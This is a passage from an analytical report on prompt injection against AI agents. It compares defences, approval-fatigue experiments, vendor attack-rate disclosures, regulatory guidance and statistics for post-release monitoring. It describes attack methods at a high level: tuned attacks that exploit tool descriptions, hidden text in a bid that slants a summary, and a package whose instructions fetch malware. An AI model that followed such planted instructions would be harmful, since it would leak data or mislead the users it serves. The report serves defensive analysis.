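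| RATION | AgentDyn | 68.3% → 63.3% | 53.7% → 1.4% |
| RATION | DTap | 80.7% → 80.4% | 38.7% → 16.5% |

It is unclear how much CaMeL lowers task performance on AgentDojo. Du and colleagues were comparing it with their own system, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL keeps task performance comparable on that benchmark. The zero on AgentDyn is easier to explain, because a plan written before the agent reads anything can't cover a task whose next step depends on what the agent reads.

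Secure-CUA seems to avoid most of that drawback, though it takes about three times as long as an undefended agent, and in one setting it lowered Claude Opus 5's task completion rate by 13 percentage points. Its security depends on a proof that assumes someone has correctly labeled every part of the screen an attacker could control. In the tests, the researchers wrote the labeling rules by hand for four known sites. An agent that browses the open web would need reliable labels for sites nobody has examined.

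RATION takes firm limits from the user's request, such as a named recipient or at most $200 per transfer, and blocks any action that breaks them. It also learns how many actions similar tasks normally take, and prompts the agent to reconsider when a task exceeds that number. This preserves nearly all ordinary work but offers no guarantee. In DTap's telecom tasks, tuning attacks against RATION raised their success rate from 6.4% to 15.7%. Most of the tuned attacks exploited the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION treats as trusted. Restoring the original descriptions before each run cut the rate to 1.2%.

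### How often people approve without reading

Meta's rule calls for human approval when a task needs all three properties, and OpenAI's browser agent asks before it buys something or sends an email. Approval requests protect users only if people read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe.

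Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The results also show that a tired reviewer adds little to an automatic check. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If the two kinds of error had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16. Using both would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

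The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. But the commands were obviously dangerous, and an attacker would try to make a harmful request look routine. If people caught 13.6% of hijacked actions in the mail example, requiring confirmation would reduce compromises from five a year to about 4.3.

People seem to pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than safety concerns, but they show that people read the plans. A deployer should therefore require confirmation only for a few consequential actions, and state the recipient, the amount and the full text in each request.

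Replacing the person with a classifier still relies on a low failure rate. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, made ten injection attempts in each of 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. By the rule of three, the true share of such scenarios in which an attack would succeed could still be as high as about 4%. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompting but points to the 11% of dangerous commands it missed in the experiment. He also describes an attack it might not recognise, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to download a second, malicious package before running the tests. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

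### Matching the control to the action

A deployer can set a different control for each action an agent takes. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests identifying the most serious outcome an agent can complete before a person or another system must make an independent decision. It recommends requiring such a decision before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. The table applies this reasoning to an office assistant. A structural bar is a block outside the model that stays in force regardless of what the model decides.

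| Action | Main control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read and search | Rate-based target, with passwords and reset emails out of reach | Reading changes nothing, but the agent can leak only what it has read |
| Summarise and draft | Rate-based target | The user can compare the result with the original before acting |
| Send to a known contact | User confirmation showing the full text | The address may be safe while the message is harmful |
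| Send to a new address after reading untrusted text | Structural bar | Nobody can recall a leak, and the victim may never notice it |
| Pay a known supplier a small amount | Rate-based target, with a cap in the payment system | Banks can often reverse the payment, and the accounts reveal the fraud |
| Pay a new account or a large amount | Confirmation through a separate channel | These payments are rare enough to check by telephone |
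| Move files to the bin | Rate-based target, with a limit on the number | Someone can restore them |
| Delete files permanently or erase backups | Structural bar | Nothing remains to restore |

The deployer still needs a release threshold for actions in the rate-based rows, calculated from the number of incidents it will tolerate. For each action in the barred rows, engineers need to assume that the attacker controls the agent completely and try to get past the block. If they can't, the agent's attack success rate no longer matters for that action.

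OpenAI advises putting each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so a payment cap belongs in the payment system, not the agent's instructions. A model that reviews the agent's actions can recommend stopping, but OpenAI warns against making it the only protection against something that must never happen automatically. Auto mode's "hard denies" are a borderline case because they depend on a classifier. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending secrets to an outside destination, but it first has to recognise that an action would do so.

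An agent's permissions have to limit the kind of commitment it can make as well as the amount. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription is about to lapse. The supplier is approved and the price is within the limit, so a cap on amounts wouldn't stop the agent from renewing the subscription, even though nobody authorised it to sign a new contract.

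### What permission limits can't do

Many of the most useful tasks need the combination these rules forbid. A customer-service agent has to read messages from strangers, look up account records and reply. Letting it reply only to the person who wrote doesn't help, because that person may be the attacker. The company could instead limit each session to one customer's record, after that customer has logged in. A hijacked agent could then reveal that customer's data only to that customer. The agent keeps all three capabilities, but its access to private data is too narrow to be worth attacking.

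A deployer can also change an agent's permissions between stages of a task. Meta suggests that an agent could start with access to the internet and no private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This suits research that ends in a report for the user, but not work that alternates between the two stages, such as negotiating a delivery date with a supplier while checking the company's stock. Meta acknowledges that its rule fits poorly with background work, where no one is available to approve the agent's actions.

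An agent can do harm through its answers alone, even if its permissions are limited. Suppose a manager asks for a summary of three bids, and one bidder has hidden text in its proposal that makes the assistant play down the other two. The manager signs with that bidder, though the assistant hasn't sent a message, made a payment or deleted a file. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode doesn't prevent this, since an injection in a file can still make an answer less accurate. Meta likewise says its rule doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's response. In the computer-use design from *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), the planner never sees the untrusted text but may still pass it on in "non-consequential actions", which include answering the user.

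Even if an agent can only read and write drafts, its answers can have serious consequences when someone acts on them. A deployer can reduce this risk by linking each claim in a summary to its source passage and by having people read the originals before large decisions. Without these checks, protection against a slanted summary depends on how often the model resists adversarial inputs, so the deployer still needs to measure its failure rate.

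## What have developers and public bodies required before releasing agents?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have described how they defend agents against injection, but none of the release documents discussed here gives a maximum allowed attack success rate. Anthropic and OpenAI released agents with weaknesses they knew about and kept adding protections afterwards. British and American guidance is voluntary and the EU AI Act is binding, but none of them sets a numerical limit.

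### Anthropic's browser extension

Claude for Chrome, later renamed Claude in Chrome, reads web pages, clicks, types and fills in forms using the accounts its user is logged in to. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes the first release, a trial with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. In 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios, 23.6% of attacks succeeded without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Anthropic ran these tests in an autonomous mode, in which the agent asks for permission less often, so users who kept the normal confirmation requests had some extra protection. Anthropic also blocked the agent from financial websites and some other types of site.

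Before a wider release, Anthropic wanted to consider more kinds of attack and get the attack rates "much closer to zero". This is the closest thing to a release threshold in the extension's history, but Anthropic set no numerical target. The table combines the dates in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* with the attack rates the company announced at each step.

| Date | Who could use the extension | Attacks that succeeded with safeguards on |
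|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | No new figure |
| 29 September 2025 | Everyone on the Max waiting list | No new figure |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% to 2.4%, depending on the model |
| 18 December 2025 | All paying subscribers | No new figure |
| August 2026 | General release, with automatic approval of actions | 0% to 0.3%, depending on the model |

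The three sets of figures come from different tests. For the November test, Anthropic used an adaptive attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The 1.4% result applied only to users who chose Claude Opus 4.5, and the rate was 2.4% for those who chose Haiku 4.5, a faster model. In announcing these results, Anthropic called even 1% a meaningful risk, so it was willing to widen access at a level it still considered risky.

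A lower success rate per attack doesn't necessarily mean fewer compromises in total. The new safeguards cut the rate for Sonnet 4.5 from 10.8% to 1.9%, a factor of 5.7. If each user faces the same number of attacks, total compromises fall only when the number of users grows by less than that factor. Access had already grown tenfold in the first three weeks.

In August 2026 Anthropic also stopped requiring users to approve every step the agent took, provided an automatic check was on. *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes this check, which compares each consequential action with the user's request and blocks any that don't match. The agent still asked before making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic left the extension off by default for large organisations and acknowledged that its measures could not eliminate the risk.

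Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports a harder test, with stronger attacks from professional testers. Opus 4.5, with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, failed against 16.7% of the attacks, twelve times the 1.4% rate reported when Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers. The safeguards had also lost most of their effect. They cut the rate from 8.0% to 1.4% in the November test, but only from 17.6% to 16.7% in the harder one. The settings differed between the tests, which may explain part of the change, but the most likely reason is that the safeguards had learned to recognise older attacks.

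With the current safeguards, no attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic reviewed the successful attacks by hand, found that all were in low-severity scenarios, and released the extension while still working on a fix. It therefore didn't require an attack success rate of zero for every model, and it took severity into account.

### OpenAI's Atlas browser and always-on agents

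OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, according to Nolan (2025). About two months later, on 22 December, OpenAI announced that it had retrained the browser's agent and strengthened its safeguards because the company's automated attacker had found a new class of successful injections. The announcement contains no attack success rate for the agent before or after the update.

Since OpenAI thinks prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, it can't make a complete solution a condition of release. It relies on finding and fixing attacks quickly. When its automated attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it and uses records of the attack to improve monitoring. This works best if OpenAI finds the attack before criminals do. Its attacker has one advantage over them because it can read the agent's private reasoning.

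OpenAI also asked users to reduce their own risk, for example by staying logged out of websites when a task doesn't need an account and by giving the agent narrow instructions. These precautions limit what a hijacked agent can reach, but the tasks people most want to hand over often need an account.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI added prompt-injection results to the GPT-5.6 system card in August 2026. Between 2.94% and 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded, depending on the model version. Customers who read the card before the update would not have found these rates.

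On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer and browser. They follow up on work by email, text message and Slack. A dot looks for things to do without waiting for a request, so it is more likely to read new messages from strangers. OpenAI ran two automated tests with GPT-Red.

In the first test, each of 100 runs delivered 500 emails to a dot, 166 of them attacks. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In the second, GPT-Red repeatedly revised a single email, using the dot's responses and tool calls as feedback. None of its 2,638 attempts across 100 such chains succeeded.

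Emails in the same run went to the same agent, so it is safer to count runs than emails. If all 16,600 emails were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1 in 5,500. Counting runs, up to 3% could contain a successful attack at 95% confidence. The same limit applies to the chains. In the first test, a third of the mail was malicious, which may have made the agent unusually wary. The second test avoided this by using a new agent for each attempt, so none had seen earlier attacks.

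Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules, retested selected scenarios, and then released the agents while still working on known vulnerabilities. It judged the release appropriate because the attacks were often hard to reproduce and typically needed a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques across several apps.

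Like the economic argument discussed earlier, this reasoning is weakest when the attacker has a valuable target, which can justify the preparation and repeated attempts at an attack that works only occasionally. People who use an always-on agent may also often give it permissive instructions, since they want it to work without supervision.

### What companies disclose

Google has published its process for testing Workspace, its mail and office software, but not the results. According to Gavish, staff and automated systems search for attacks, Google pays outside researchers who report them, and invited researchers attack features at live events before release. Google adds each new attack to a catalogue, generates variants, and runs simulated attacks with and without each defence. Gavish reports that training has reduced the attack success rate against Gemini but doesn't give the rate. Google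 may apply a numerical threshold internally, but outsiders can't check whether a feature met one.

In mid-2026 VentureBeat compared what four companies had disclosed. The table adds OpenAI's later releases.

| Product or model | What the developer tested | Attempts | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use, browsing | 1 to 200 per scenario | On and off for coding, computer use and browsing |
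| GPT-5.5 | Connections to outside services | One overall score | Not separated |
| Gemini 3 | No published injection rate | – | – |
| Meta's LlamaFirewall | 97 AgentDojo tasks | One overall score | On and off |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | Coding, tool use, computer use | 1, 10 and 15 | On |
| Dots | Email | About 26 per chain on average | Confirmation rules on |

These differences can make a more open company look worse. GPT-5.5 resisted 96.3% of known attacks through outside services, so it failed against 3.7%. Professional attackers who could adapt succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 in a browser without safeguards. That rate is more than eight times as high, but the test was much harder. VentureBeat argues that this makes Anthropic's high figure the more useful one. Buyers who simply choose the vendor with the lowest published number encourage vendors to publish results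 from easy tests.

A published result may also not apply to the product a customer buys. With safeguards on, the browser rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.5%, but those safeguards came with Anthropic's own applications, not with browser agents that other companies built on the model through Anthropic's programming interface. VentureBeat advises buyers to run their own test and set a pass threshold before any agent goes live, but doesn't suggest a number.

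### When companies retire a test

Developers stop using a test once their models resist nearly every attack in it. Anthropic retired its first browser test after no attack succeeded against three of its newest models, even without safeguards. OpenAI dropped two older tests from its September 2026 card for the same reason. One of them covered connections to outside services, and GPT-5.5 had scored 96.3% on it in April.

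Retiring such a test makes sense because it can no longer show which model is safer. But the developer then can't measure progress across the change unless it runs an older model on the replacement. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.5. On the new browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5, a 4.6-fold improvement. Comparing the 3.8% with Opus 4.5's 8.0% from November would have suggested only a 2.1-fold improvement.

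A company can also keep a retired test as a regression check, which shows whether an update has reopened an old weakness. OpenAI already does this for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's refusals.

A product can meet a published release threshold on one test and miss it on a harder one. If Anthropic had promised in November 2025 to release only configurations with an attack success rate below 2%, Opus 4.5 would have passed then but missed the threshold by a wide margin on a harder test nine months later. I think developers should publish thresholds anyway, because outsiders could then see when a company had lowered its standard. Each threshold should specify the test and the attacker's resources, and the developer should recheck its current products whenever it adopts a stronger test.

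### What public bodies ask for

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice by David C, its technical director for platforms research. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* compares prompt injection with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop the older attack by making the database treat whatever the visitor types as data. Language models don't separate instructions from data in this way, so David C expects that some risk of prompt injection will always remain.

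David C advises developers to assume that an attacker could gain direct use of any tool the agent has, and to limit the damage with controls that don't depend on a language model. He also warns against products that claim to stop injection altogether. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. This comes close to a release rule because it gives deployers a condition for holding back. But the advice isn't binding, and each organisation has to decide how much risk it can tolerate.

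In the United States, CAISI has concentrated on how to test agents. CAISI and British testers wrote new attacks for an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tried them on tasks they had not used to develop the attacks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack. In a separate test of five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

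CAISI recommends reporting results for each harmful task as well as the average, because sending a harmless email to a stranger is far less serious than sending out a user's files and demanding a ransom. It also argues that tests must keep changing as attackers adapt. CAISI explains how developers should measure s but doesn't set a maximum for it.

US agencies have since turned to broader guidance. In January, the government requested information on how to secure agents through a notice in the Federal Register (2026). In November, NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, published draft terminology for attacks on agents, open for comment until 18 December. Shared terms could make company reports easier to compare, but only if companies also agree on what to test.

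NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is more specific about what to do after something goes wrong. It lists ten voluntary practices, which include monitoring for unexpected activity, shutting it down, notifying the government, and checking containment before an agent resumes work. The practices are mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. The agencies' definition of a control incident excludes actions directed by an adversary, so it doesn't cover a hijacked agent. A deployer could still use the same steps after a successful injection.

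The EU AI Act (2024) is the binding measure here. Its Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. An agent that ranks job applicants would usually count as high-risk, while a general mail assistant usually would not. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents. Neither article sets an acceptable attack success rate, so a company must judge how much resistance is appropriate and be ready to defend that judgement to a regulator.

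### Revising the decision after release

Staged access limits the damage from a weakness that testing missed, but a small trial can't confirm a low attack success rate. Suppose each user's agent receives 0.25 attacks a year, the illustrative figure used earlier for one person's mail. In three months, 1,000 users' agents would receive about 60 attacks. At a 1.4% success rate, the developer would expect 0.9 compromises and have roughly a 40% chance of seeing none. The trial could still show the developer what real attacks look like, which was one of Anthropic's stated aims.

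A product can also change while its name stays the same. Anthropic made Sonnet 4.5 the extension's default model on 29 September 2025 and replaced it with Haiku 4.5 on 15 October. A company that tested the extension between those dates would have had results for a model that many of its staff no longer used. Deployers should repeat their tests whenever the model, the safeguards or the agent's permissions change.

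When a new attack appears, restricting the agent is usually faster than retraining it. In Workspace, a central system holds the rules on user confirmation, web links and which tools an agent may use together. As Gavish explains, Google's staff can therefore respond to an urgent threat by changing the configuration and retrain the detectors later.

Deployers also need to decide in advance what will trigger such a response. Consider again the company with 10,000 mail assistants, which expects five compromises a year, or 1.25 a quarter. Suppose it notices every compromise and investigates whenever a quarter has at least four. By the Poisson distribution used earlier, the chance of reaching the trigger with λ expected compromises in a quarter is

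1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6).

The next table shows how long the company would wait, on average, after attacks became more frequent.

| Change in attacks | Expected compromises a quarter | Chance of reaching the trigger | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 4% | 6.5 years (a false alarm) |
| Doubled | 2.5 | 24% | About a year |
| Four times as many | 5 | 73% | About four months |
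| Ten times as many | 12.5 | 99.8% | Three months |

The company would take about a year to detect a doubling and would suffer about ten compromises in that time. If it noticed only one compromise in five, it would expect to see 0.25 a quarter and would need to lower the trigger to two for much chance of reacting. Even then, it would take nearly three years to detect a doubling and would suffer about 28 compromises in that time.

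Attempted attacks are far more common than successful ones, so counting them gives an earlier warning. David C recommends logging an agent's tool calls, since failed calls may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack. The example company receives about 48 attacks a week. If it recognised a tenth of them, it would count about five a week and would probably notice a doubling within a month. The company would still need to plant its own test attacks, because these counts would not reveal a new payload that succeeded more often if the number of attacks stayed the same.

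The company shouldn't wait for a statistical trigger if the harm is irreversible. One confirmed leak is reason enough to stop the assistants from sending mail until engineers know whether the same payload works on other accounts.
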